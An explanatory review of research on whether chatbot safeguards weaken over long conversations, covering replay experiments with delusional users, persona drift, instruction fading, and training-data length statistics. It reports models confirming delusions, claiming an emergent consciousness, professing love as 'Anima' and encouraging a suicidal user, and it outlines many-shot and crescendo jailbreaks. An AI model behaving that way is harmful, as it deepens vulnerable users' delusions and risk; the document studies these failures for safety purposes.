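| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Falls from 0.33 to 0.04 by turn 50 | Rises from 1.71 to 2.71 by turn 50 |
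| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | No clear change | Rises from 1.96 to 2.79 by turn 50, then 2.47 |

GPT-4o changed the most. With no history, it told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness. After 116 turns, it called itself "an emergent mind". Gemini 3 Pro often challenged Lee's beliefs at first, but its score for doing so fell from 1.75 out of 3 to 0.25 once it had read 50 turns. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 for risk with no history, so it had little safe behaviour to lose.

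GPT-5.2 Instant was more lenient without earlier conversation. When Lee wrote, with no history, that he had become an administrator of the simulation, it treated this as a metaphor and offered to help him write a creative manifesto. When he asked for experiments to test the simulation, it suggested some with no history, as a way to disprove the idea, but after 50 turns it refused and warned him that his interpretations were becoming fixed. Claude Opus 4.5 typically stopped the conversation, admitted that the earlier replies had reinforced the delusion, and urged Lee to contact other people. But in one reply after the full history, it assured Lee that his awakening was real before advising him not to recruit followers.

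GPT-4o's rise is too large to be explained by the four extra messages that the models received only after the full history, one of which was a veiled expression of suicidal intent. The raters scored the replies to three of these messages, and the average of 2.12 may include those scores. Even if it includes three scores of 3, the maximum, the replies to the twelve shared messages must still average at least 1.90. Claude's dip from 2.79 to 2.47 is much less certain, because the difference between 50 and 116 turns on the twelve shared messages was not statistically significant.

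As the history got longer, its content also became more delusional. By turn 50, Lee and the chatbot shared a theory about the simulation, but the more extreme elements had not yet appeared. By turn 116, the chatbot had a name, Anima, and claimed that its consciousness was growing, while Lee believed that he could edit reality. Nicholls and colleagues expect that an equally long but unremarkable conversation would do much less harm. The condition with no history was also unusual, because some of Lee's messages refer to a shared past that the model couldn't see.

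One of their side experiments shows that content can have this effect even without a long conversation. When Lee declared his love with no earlier conversation, Grok replied that it had no feelings. The researchers then rewrote the message so that it called the model Anima and mentioned shared discoveries. This time Grok answered as Anima and said it loved him too. They saw similar reversals when they reworded several other messages. These results come from one model, but each reversal took only a few details in a single message.

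### Different content at the same length

Another way to separate the effects of length and content is to hold length constant and change the content. An early test of how models respond to delusions, psychosis-bench (Yeung et al., 2025), used short, scripted conversations with a simulated user. Many models confirmed the user's delusions. A test this short can compare models, but it can't show how they respond after fifty turns.

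*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) reused that earlier work's three scales, which measure whether a reply confirms a delusion, enables harm or directs the user to help. It added a matched control by having a language model play 30 invented people, each in two versions of a 16-turn conversation. In both versions the person became increasingly distressed and, in the last four turns, expressed an intention to harm themselves or others. Only one version also contained a delusion, such as a belief in a divine mission.

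In the delusional version, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. In the control version, every model stayed below 6%. Both versions had the same number of turns, so the differences between them can't come from conversation length.

In the last four turns, the small model OLMo 3 7B also directed distressed users to support less often if they were deluded (8.3% of replies, compared with 37.2% if they were not). Yet when the researchers had the models rate the user's distress before replying, the models recognised it almost as often with the delusion as without it. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B instead offered help more often to deluded users. Nicholls and colleagues similarly found that more signs of a delusion led to safer replies from GPT-5.2 Instant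 and Claude Opus 4.5.

In the turn-by-turn results, safeguards don't appear to weaken as conversations get longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 directed deluded users to help in 67% of conversations as soon as the users showed mild distress, and in nearly all conversations by turn 8. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 30B stayed near zero throughout, so they had almost no safeguard that could weaken. How quickly distress built up made no detectable difference, although it could vary only a little within 16 turns.

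Results are more consistent when users deliberately try to obtain harmful replies. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that three open-weight models became less safe as such conversations went on.

### Testing the chat product itself

All the length tests so far sent text to models through a developer interface, without the other layers of a product like ChatGPT. To check how much this matters, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Half ran through the developer interface and half in ChatGPT, where research assistants copied in the messages by hand. A language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grandiose ideas or pseudoscience. Two research assistants graded every reply.

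GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as in ChatGPT, where it suggested outside help 40 times more often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and ChatGPT did somewhat worse. No simple correction can therefore turn a result from the developer interface into an estimate for ChatGPT.

In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested seeking help about equally often overall, but their timing differed. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at turn 4 and then became rarer, while GPT-5's started low and increased until near the end. An average over the whole conversation would have hidden this difference. GPT-4o's pattern is the closest match in any of these tests to the crisis-line example in OpenAI's August 2025 post.

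These curves are rough because they rest on only 14 conversations per model and interface. The two graders agreed only moderately on individual behaviours, with a correlation of 0.41. The simulated user reacted to each reply, so the two models received different messages at turn 15. GPT-5 may have suggested help more often because its user sounded worse by then.

The developer interface also gave different results at different times. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour on the same 14 opening messages. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model's name in the interface was the same. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that a developer can change a model's behaviour drastically without announcing it. Reports of GPT-5 results should therefore include the date of testing.

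### What a replayed conversation leaves out

GPT-4o wrote the chatbot's replies in at least 64% of the DelusionEval excerpts, so GPT-5.4 was mostly continuing conversations shaped by an older and more compliant model. If GPT-5.4 had taken part from the beginning, it might have objected early, and the user might have calmed down or left. It might also have made mistakes that aren't in the transcript. The test doesn't measure which of these would matter more. It does match one real situation, in which a company replaces the model behind an ongoing chat.

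How the excerpts were chosen also affects the results. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same excerpts again, it supported delusions in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. This doesn't mean that GPT-4o had improved, because the researchers mostly chose excerpts for their bad replies, and models pick their words partly at random, so a second attempt will usually look better. The original chats may also have drawn on ChatGPT's memory and system prompt, which the replay lacked, so the researchers think their test may underestimate how often these behaviours occur in real products.

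Both replay studies score one reply per message. Random variation partly cancels out in averages over many messages, but a single reply to each can miss rare failures. GPT-5.4 never assisted self-harm in about 200 replies to the relevant excerpts. If those replies were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, and the uncertainty is greater because the excerpts come from five people. Nicholls and colleagues generated five extra replies for each of two of their 200 combinations of model, history and message. Claude's replies were all alike, while Grok encouraged the suicidal user in four and hedged in one.

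Automated judges add another source of error. GPT-5.1, the judge in DelusionEval, agreed with the majority of human raters on 79.8% of messages. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.509, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the judge flags a fraction $a$ of the replies that really fail and a fraction $b$ of those that don't. If the true failure rate rises by $\Delta$, the measured rate rises by

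$$(a - b)\,\Delta.$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, a measured increase of 11 points would mean a true increase of about 18. Such errors make an effect of length look smaller than it is. A change in the judge's accuracy with length would be a worse problem. This is possible because the judge reads the whole preceding conversation, but it saw only three earlier messages when it was checked against human raters.

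Nicholls and colleagues avoided this problem by using human raters, whose scores agreed well (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But most replies had a single rater, and the raters knew how much history the model had read, which may have influenced their scores if they expected longer histories to produce worse replies. Such an expectation is unlikely to explain why two models' scores moved in the opposite direction, because the raters didn't know which model had written each reply.

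### Direction and size, model by model

The evidence that safeguards weaken is strongest for GPT-4o, where two methods with different weaknesses gave consistent results. In the replay of Lee's transcript, its replies became riskier by more than a third of the range of the three-point risk scale. In ChatGPT itself, its suggestions to seek help faded. However, the replay used the original version from May 2024, and OpenAI later released a more sycophantic one.

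Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, by nearly as much, but only one study tested it at different lengths. Grok 4.1 Fast was unsafe from the start, as were OLMo 3 and Qwen3 30B in delusional conversations, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of length.

Claude Opus 4.5 became safer over the first 50 turns and showed no reliable change after that. In a much shorter conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 also reacted more strongly as distress grew. Neither result covers chats of several hundred messages.

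Results for OpenAI's newer models are mixed, since GPT-5.2 Instant became safer with more history while GPT-5.4 became less safe. The models differ and the studies measured different things, but both results may also fit one pattern, in which some history helps a model recognise a crisis and a great deal more weakens its safeguards. GPT-5.2 Instant started from a single message, so the first 50 turns gave it warning signs it had not yet seen, and it improved no further between turns 50 and 116. GPT-5.4 started with up to 20 messages that already contained such signs. Adding 350 more, or about 49,000 words if they were as long as the rest, gave it roughly twice as much text as Lee's whole transcript but perhaps little new reason for concern. To test this pattern, researchers would have to run one model at lengths from a single message to several hundred and score it on the same scale throughout.

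For GPT-5.4, the measured effect of length is smaller than the differences between models. Even with 350 added messages, it discouraged self-harm in 58.9% of its replies. Given only the short excerpts, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 47.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 in 37.4%, and GPT-4o in 30.0%. The longer conversations are a different and possibly harder set, so this comparison may understate GPT-5.4's lead. At the lengths tested so far, a vulnerable user's risk probably depends more on the model than on the length of the conversation.

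## How can a growing conversation override safety training?

Safety training makes unsafe replies unlikely, but a conversation can make them more likely again. Researchers have proposed several explanations. All of them could apply to the same chat, but they lead to different predictions about which conversations will produce unsafe replies.

### The conversation as evidence about the next reply

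A language model predicts how a text continues, based on everything already in it. If a chatbot has agreed with its user in fifty replies, the text is likely to continue with another reply that agrees. In-context learning is the ability to pick up such a pattern from the context with no change to the model's parameters. Nicholls and colleagues describe what a model learned in training as a baseline that the conversation can redirect. In-context learning is usually helpful because it lets a model adapt to a user's vocabulary and tone, but it also lets the model adapt to delusional text.

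Some simple arithmetic shows how small pushes could add up. Let $O_0$ be the odds of an unsafe reply at the start, and let turn $i$ multiply those odds by $r_i$. After $t$ turns the odds are

$$O_t = O_0 \, r_1 r_2 \cdots r_t.$$

Suppose the odds of an unsafe reply start at 1 to 100 and every turn multiplies them by 1.1. After 50 turns they are about 1.2 to 1, so an unsafe reply is slightly more likely than a safe one. The table gives the chance of an unsafe reply for this factor and two others.

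| Turns | Each turn multiplies the odds by 1.1 | By 1.0 | By 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 25 | 9.8% | 1.0% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 54% | 1.0% | 0.005% |

This is a simplification. Real turns differ in their effect and aren't independent, and a model needn't keep a running total. But it does show that, under this explanation, length has no effect of its own. A long chat about gardening, with a factor of 1.0, should leave safeguards where they were. If harmless chats weakened them just as much, that would be evidence against the explanation. A factor below 1 would describe models that become safer with more context, perhaps because the same messages serve as evidence of a crisis.

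Deliberate attacks provide some of the best evidence. In many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues studied in 2024, an attacker fills the context with examples of the behaviour they want. The model becomes more likely to produce that behaviour as the number of examples grows, following a predictable curve. A "crescendo" attack starts with harmless requests and uses the model's own replies to move step by step towards something the model would otherwise refuse. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may operate whatever the user intends, so it could also affect conversations with people in delusional spirals, who are almost certainly not trying to defeat a safeguard.

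Models also change their answers after ordinary argument. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two opposing positions, gave them a task that filled their context, and then asked again. A "stated belief" here is just the answer a model gives. For the debates, they used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model had accepted and another had refused, and the two models argued opposite sides. They also measured behaviour, such as which tool a model chose when each choice implied a position. In separate tests, models read long political texts or did their own research. These are the percentage shifts:

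| Model | Stated belief after debate | Behaviour after debate | Stated belief after reading | Stated belief after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate, and by 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. These figures don't measure safety failures, because a model that first accepted a dangerous request and later refused it would also count as having shifted, and changing an answer to a moral dilemma after hearing a good argument may be reasonable. Still, the results show that ten rounds of text can change answers that developers might expect to stay the same.

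GPT-5 shifted more in the debates than after the reading and research, but part of that difference could come from the questions, because the debates were about morality and safety while the reading and research were about politics.

In a separate test of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 over two to ten rounds of persuasion, the models' stated beliefs shifted early and then levelled off, which wouldn't happen if each turn changed them by a constant factor. Later arguments seem to have added little new evidence. Behaviour changed more gradually and kept changing as the conversation went on. If this holds more widely, what a model says about its principles early in a chat would be a poor guide to what it will do later.

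### A formula for the tipping point

In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) try to calculate when a model will tip into undesirable output. The two George Washington University physicists also published a study of such tipping points in the journal *Patterns* in October, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

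Their formula compares three vectors from inside the model. $\mathbf{C}$ is the average of the vectors for all the tokens in the conversation so far. $\mathbf{B}$ is the average for six phrases that exemplify desirable output, such as "The Earth is round", and $\mathbf{D}$ is the average for six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The dot product of two vectors is larger the more they point the same way and the longer they are. The quantity

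$$x = \mathbf{C} \cdot (\mathbf{D} - \mathbf{B})$$

is therefore positive when the conversation overlaps more with the undesirable phrases, and the model should then produce undesirable output at once. When $x$ is negative, desirable output comes first, but it may not last. Johnson and Huo estimate how many phrases the model writes before the shift:

$$n^* \approx \frac{x}{\mathbf{B} \cdot \mathbf{B} - \mathbf{B} \cdot \mathbf{D}} \; e^{\,\mathbf{B} \cdot \mathbf{C} - \mathbf{B} \cdot \mathbf{B}}.$$

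A delayed shift requires $\mathbf{B} \cdot \mathbf{D} > \mathbf{B} \cdot \mathbf{B}$, which means desirable text overlaps more with the undesirable phrases than with itself. This can happen if $\mathbf{D}$ is the longer vector. Each desirable phrase the model writes then brings it closer to the shift. With the invented values $\mathbf{B} = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{D} = (1.5, 1)$ and $\mathbf{C} = (2, -2)$, the fraction is $-1 / -0.5 = 2$ and the exponential is about 2.7, so the shift should come after five or six phrases. If $\mathbf{B} \cdot \mathbf{B}$ is larger than $\mathbf{B} \cdot \mathbf{D}$, output that starts out desirable stays desirable.

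Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters: GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium from OpenAI, three Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, and two OPT models from Meta. Each model continued three loaded questions, such as "Are vaccines dangerous?". The formula correctly predicted whether the shift would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. Johnson and Huo compare this with the 50% expected from guessing, which is a fair baseline only if the two outcomes are equally common. If most shifts were immediate, always guessing "immediate" would also be right more than half the time.

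All seven are base models, so they had no safety training for a conversation to override. Johnson and Huo argue that the mechanism must lie deeper than safety training, because GPT-2 tips without it and modern chatbots tip despite it. Their argument would be more convincing if they had calculated the vectors for a modern chatbot. Instead, they matched features of the formula to reports by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had tested ten chatbots with users who seemed to be planning violence. The share of harmful replies ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. These results confirm that chatbots fail and that some fail more often than others, but many theories would predict that. The small models still matter in their own right, because *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), an earlier paper on the formula, concerns models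 that run offline on phones with little safety oversight.

The formula forecasts a shift within a single reply. For whole conversations, Johnson and Huo derived an extended version and tested its consequences on 207,443 chatbot replies from the logs that Moore, Mehta and colleagues collected. They estimated odds ratios, which give the factor by which the odds of a harmful reply change with each predictor:

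| Predictor of a harmful reply | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was harmful | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| The user's latest message was harmful | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

This finding fits the idea that a conversation's content matters more than its length. It equally supports in-context learning in general, because the analysis used labels on the messages and no vectors from inside a model. The analysis also can't show that earlier harmful content caused the later replies. Some users or subjects might draw harmful replies throughout a conversation, in which case early harm would predict later harm without causing it.

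Johnson and Huo go too far in saying that the log result for length rules out length-based explanations. In the replay test by Moore, Mock and colleagues, GPT-5.4 supported delusions more often as the history grew, even when the share of bad earlier replies stayed the same. Most of the logged conversations were with GPT-4o, so the results may conflict because the models differ. The replay is the better test of length because it was a controlled experiment.

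### Do early instructions fade?

Another explanation starts with the system prompt, which makes up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether chatbots keep following it. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other with different system prompts. For example, the tested copy might be told to reply in French and the copy playing the user to be joyful. At each turn, they replaced the user's message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by how likely it was to be French.

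Across 200 conversations between two copies of the same model, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instructions significantly less well within eight turns, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. LLaMA2 also gradually began to follow the instructions given to the copy playing the user, which it could have picked up only from that copy's messages. This again looks like in-context learning. But the researchers also ran the test without giving the simulated user any instructions, and concluded that the user's instructions hadn't caused the drift.

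They suspected the attention mechanism. When a model writes a token, each of its attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ at step $t$, the system prompt $s$ receives

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \in s} \alpha_{t,i}.$$

If a head spread its attention evenly, $\pi(t)$ would equal the system prompt's share of the text and shrink a little with every token. In one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, $\pi(t)$ instead stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and fell sharply between turns. So the amount of text alone can't explain the drop, and something about the arrival of the user's messages seems to matter.

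The researchers note that they observed the two declines together and did not show that one caused the other. They then artificially increased the attention weight on the system prompt, which balanced instruction-following and overall performance better than two other methods did. This result makes the attention hypothesis more plausible, but extra attention might help a model follow a neglected instruction whatever the reason for the neglect. LLaMA2 and GPT-3.5 both date from 2023, so the size of their drift is very weak evidence about current models.

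Even if early instructions fade, this can explain only some safety failures. It applies to rules that an operator writes into the system prompt, such as an instruction to mention a helpline. Trained safeguards are in the model's parameters, so they don't depend on the influence of early text. Experiments on the character that models adopt have found cases where a model became less safe with no system prompt, which shows that another mechanism was at work.

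### Drifting away from the assistant

A base model can write as any character, from a consultant to a ghost. Post-training teaches it to play a helpful assistant, but it can still play the others. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) move away from the assistant character during a conversation.

They chose 275 roles, such as jester, oracle and reviewer, and used five different prompts for each. Every model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second model discarded answers that didn't fit the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the vectors inside the model while it was answering, then did the same for its default character. The axis is the difference

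$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}},$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is an average vector. Projecting a new reply's vector onto $v$ gives a single number, high when the model is in its usual character and low when it is far from it.

There is good evidence that this number measures something real. When the researchers looked for the direction along which the roles varied most, without labelling which role was the assistant, they found a direction close to $v$ in all three models. Pushing a model's vectors away from the assistant made it more likely to claim a human life story or, in two of the models, to write in mystical prose. Pushing them towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character.

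To see when models drift without such a push, Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models had no system prompt. They stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. The messages that kept models in character were mostly practical, such as requests for a checklist. Those that led them out of character included emotional disclosures, demands to reflect on their own nature, and requests like "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out".

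Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message and much less on the model's previous position, so the change is only partly a gradual slide. The latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The 53% to 77% may partly reflect the difference between therapy chats and coding chats. The conversation still matters indirectly, since few people open with the kind of message they send at turn 15.

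In one case study, researchers told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its vectors returned to the normal range. It then refused half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport, although the instruction to play the broker was still in its context. So a conversation can also move a model back toward its normal behavior, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safeguards simply weaken as a conversation gets longer.

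A model could drift without becoming harmful, for example by taking on the role of a kindly poet. To measure how drift relates to harm, the researchers gave Qwen and the other models various roles in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. Distance from the assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models at the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers.

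Correlation leaves open whether the drift causes the harm. The researchers therefore prevented it by setting a floor $\tau$ under the projection, which changes each vector $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

The method raises vectors below the floor to the floor and leaves the rest unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The setting was chosen as the best of many partly for its results on these same prompts, so the true reduction may be a little smaller.

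The floor also changed longer conversations. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama, stopped wanting to talk to anyone else, and eventually talked about leaving the world behind. Llama was cautious at first but ended up endorsing the idea. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the floor in place, Llama recognised serious distress and suggested contact with other people. This is fairly direct evidence that drift contributed to the failure. But the models tested had no reasoning training and were not among the most capable, and other models played most of the users.

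The explanation would be much weaker if current chatbots gave most of their unsafe replies while still near the assistant end. That is quite possible for flattery, since an eager assistant could flatter users without changing character. GPT-4o's claim to be "an emergent mind" after 116 turns looks more like a change of character, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine its vectors to confirm that.

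### When user and model reinforce each other

A model's replies also change what the user believes and writes next. Nicholls and colleagues describe case reports in which people begin with practical questions and move on to personal or philosophical ones. The user's ideas shape the replies, which make those ideas more elaborate and more convincing. The user can come to find the chatbot more credible than family and doctors.

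A toy model shows why such a loop could be sensitive to small changes. Let $b_t$ be the strength of a user's false belief at turn $t$. Suppose the reply supports it with strength $g\,b_t$, and the user's next belief is $k$ times as strong as that support:

$$b_{t+1} = k\,g\,b_t.$$

With $g = 1.2$ and $k = 0.9$, the belief grows by 8% a turn and is 47 times as strong after 50 turns. If the model only matches the user's enthusiasm, so that $g = 1$, the belief shrinks by 10% a turn and nearly disappears. Real beliefs don't follow such an equation and can't grow without limit, but the example suggests that a slightly less encouraging model might prevent a spiral, even with the same user.

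There is plenty of evidence that users influence models, including the odds ratio of 2.7 for a harmful message from the user. The evidence that models influence users is weaker. It comes mainly from case reports and chat logs, where a person's beliefs might have grown stronger without the chatbot. Replay tests can't measure this influence because they fix the user's messages in advance. Simulated users react to the model, but they are language models themselves and may be easier or harder to convince than people. An experiment could randomly assign volunteers to chatbots that either encourage or question a mild, harmless belief. If the volunteers' later messages were the same in both groups, mutual reinforcement would be a poor explanation.

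As with the flattery that Brooks received, the harm in such a loop builds up gradually, so checks that judge one message at a time could miss it. In the earlier arithmetic, each turn multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by only 1.1. An alarm set to go off when a single turn multiplied the odds by 10 would not go off in any of the 50 turns, although together they multiply the odds by 117. Crescendo attacks deliberately exploit this weakness. Nicholls and colleagues also cite studies in which models handled indirect or ambiguous warning signs worse than open statements of crisis. They distinguish overt praise from a subtler mirroring of the user's worldview, which a filter for flattery might miss.

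This argument rests mostly on how such checks work, and it has limits. A check on single messages can still catch an openly dangerous reply, even at turn 50. Replies that are harmful only because of what came before are harder to catch. Llama's last message to the attached user spoke of leaving behind the pain and heartache of the real world, which someone who hadn't read the rest of the conversation could mistake for comfort.

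## In what sense is a long conversation outside the training data?

One explanation for both effects is that models learn from short conversations and then struggle with long ones. This explains why safeguards weaken after hundreds of messages much better than it explains why accuracy falls at the second turn. Conversations of hundreds of messages seem to be very rare in published training data, but conversations with two or more turns are not always rare. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3 models on many of them.

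### How long people talk to chatbots

Several collections of real chats show how long conversations usually are. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations between about 210,000 people and 25 models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains chats from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish them. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public, collected to capture how people use commercial products. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses ChatGPT histories that 300 people requested and donated. *PIPPA* (2023) contains chats from the role-play service Character.AI, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer-service chatbot.

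| Conversations | Mean | Median | Longer ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2.0 turns | 1 turn | About a third go beyond one turn |
| WildChat, first release | 2.5 turns | 1 turn | 41% go beyond one turn, 3.7% beyond ten |
| Publicly shared chats | 4.6 turns | 2 turns | A few run to hundreds of turns |
| Customer service | Not given | 3 turns | The 95th percentile is ten turns |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | 6.0 turns | Not given | Standard deviation of 17.8 turns |
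| Character.AI role-play | 40.4 messages | 10 messages | The longest has 11,491 messages |

*PIPPA* calls its unit a "turn" but probably counts single messages. Even after halving, its mean is about 20 turns, far above the others.

An exact share above 50 turns is harder to find, but the mean limits how large it can be. Every conversation has at least one turn, so if $L$ is the number of turns and $\mu$ its mean,

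$$P(L > 50) \le \frac{\mu - 1}{50}.$$

A later WildChat release has 4.7 million conversations with a mean of 1.7 turns, so at most 1.4% of them go beyond 50 turns. For the donated histories, the maximum is 10%. The true shares are probably much lower, because a collection could reach its maximum only if every other conversation stopped after one turn.

Counting conversations understates how often a model has to reply deep into one. A 100-turn chat gives the model 100 inputs, and a single exchange gives it one. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of conversation length, the average reply comes at turn

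$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}{\mu} + 1\right).$$

The average reply comes at about turn 4 in the later WildChat release, where $\sigma$ is 3.2, and at about turn 30 in the donated histories. A few very long conversations raise these averages, so most replies come earlier. But long contexts are still a bigger part of real use than the medians suggest.

WildChat probably makes conversations look too short. Nearly 95% of the people in the later release had only one conversation, and they all knew that researchers would publish it. The donated histories may make conversations look too long, since Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Heavy use can't fully explain the difference, though, because WildChat users who met the same conditions still averaged only 2.6 turns. The average also depends on which conversations are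 counted. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) gives a mean of 7.5 turns for the publicly shared ChatGPT conversations it analysed, compared with 5.3 for all of those that Yan and colleagues collected.

### How long the training conversations are

Open datasets for supervised fine-tuning vary a lot in conversation length. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) counts the messages in two of the largest. In Tulu 3, from the institute that makes Olmo, 95.5% of the 911,782 examples have a single turn and 1.8% have two. Each longer length accounts for less than 0.8%.

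Probably only a little over 40% of the other dataset, SmolTalk, is multi-turn, and almost all of those conversations end after the third turn. Djuhera and colleagues class 70% of the dataset as multi-turn, but that includes examples with only three messages, which make up 28% of the dataset. Three messages can't make two complete turns, so these examples probably consist of a system prompt and one exchange. Nearly all the other examples classed as multi-turn have six messages (39.8% of the dataset).

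Safety examples seem to be shorter still. The Tulu 3 dataset has 111,165 safety examples, but only 40,963 of its examples on any subject have more than one turn. The dataset includes 94,470 conversations from WildChat. If 41% of these have more than one turn, as in WildChat's first release, they account for about 38,700 of the multi-turn examples, which leaves very few that could be about safety. A model trained on this dataset would therefore learn to refuse harmful requests almost entirely from examples where the request comes in the first message.

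Meta has disclosed more about its fine-tuning data than most large developers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning examples averaged 4.7 turns and 846 tokens. The paper seems to count the final reply as a separate turn, in which case 4.7 turns means two or three exchanges. In the preference data, where annotators chatted with the models and compared two replies at each turn, dialogues averaged 3.8 turns. The earlier *Llama 2* paper (2023) describes more than a million comparisons for safety and helpfulness, and says that Meta deliberately collected more multi-turn samples as the work went on.

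Other developers' mixtures may be very different from these. Djuhera and colleagues point out that most of the post-training data behind leading models is not public. OpenAI and Anthropic can see very long conversations in their own products and may well train on similar ones. Outsiders can't tell how unusual a 200-turn chat is compared with the training data for GPT-5.4 or Claude, which weakens any claim about distribution shift in those models.

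### Four differences between training and use

A long conversation can differ from a model's training in its length, how much of it the model wrote, who is talking, and what they are talking about. It can also call for behavior that training didn't reward.

A conversation can be unusually long in turns but not in tokens, or the reverse. About 0.11% of Llama 3's fine-tuning examples teach the model to work with long texts. These average 38,136 tokens but only 6.7 turns, because they are mostly about long documents and collections of code. The general English conversations in the fine-tuning data average 6.3 turns and fewer than 1,000 tokens. Llama 3 was therefore trained on texts as long as the chat with Lee that Nicholls and colleagues replayed, but probably on very few with more than a hundred short turns.

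In use, a model continues from its own earlier replies, including the bad ones. The conversation histories used in training often contain fewer bad replies. When Meta's annotators taught Llama 3 to use tools, they chose the better of two messages, or corrected one if both had major problems, and only the chosen or corrected message stayed in the conversation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes continuing with the chosen answer as the usual practice when people rate every reply.

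Suppose that 10% of a model's replies contain an error, that errors are independent, and that an annotator who sees two replies always keeps a correct one if there is one. Only 1% of the replies in the training histories will contain an error. After ten replies, the shares of histories with at least one error are

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\% \text{ in training}, \qquad 1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\% \text{ in use}.$$

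The gap between training and use exists from the second turn, when the history contains only one reply but errors are already ten times as common in use as in the training data. Developers can narrow it by adding mistakes to the training data. Meta did this for programming by training Llama 3 on dialogues in which it received its own faulty code and the resulting error messages and had to fix the problem.

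Long chats differ from short ones in subject as well as length. Anthropic studied conversations in which people came to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons. Chats with 50 or more human messages were rare, and they often moved into past trauma, existential questions or shared creative writing, according to AINews. BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship* quotes the company's finding that counselling or coaching conversations "occasionally morph into companionship" as they get longer.

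A rare subject can dominate the longest chats. In an invented example, 2% of conversations are about companionship, and 10% of these pass 50 turns, compared with 0.1% of all others. Companionship then accounts for

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.1}{0.02 \times 0.1 + 0.98 \times 0.001} \approx 67\%$$

of the conversations above 50 turns.

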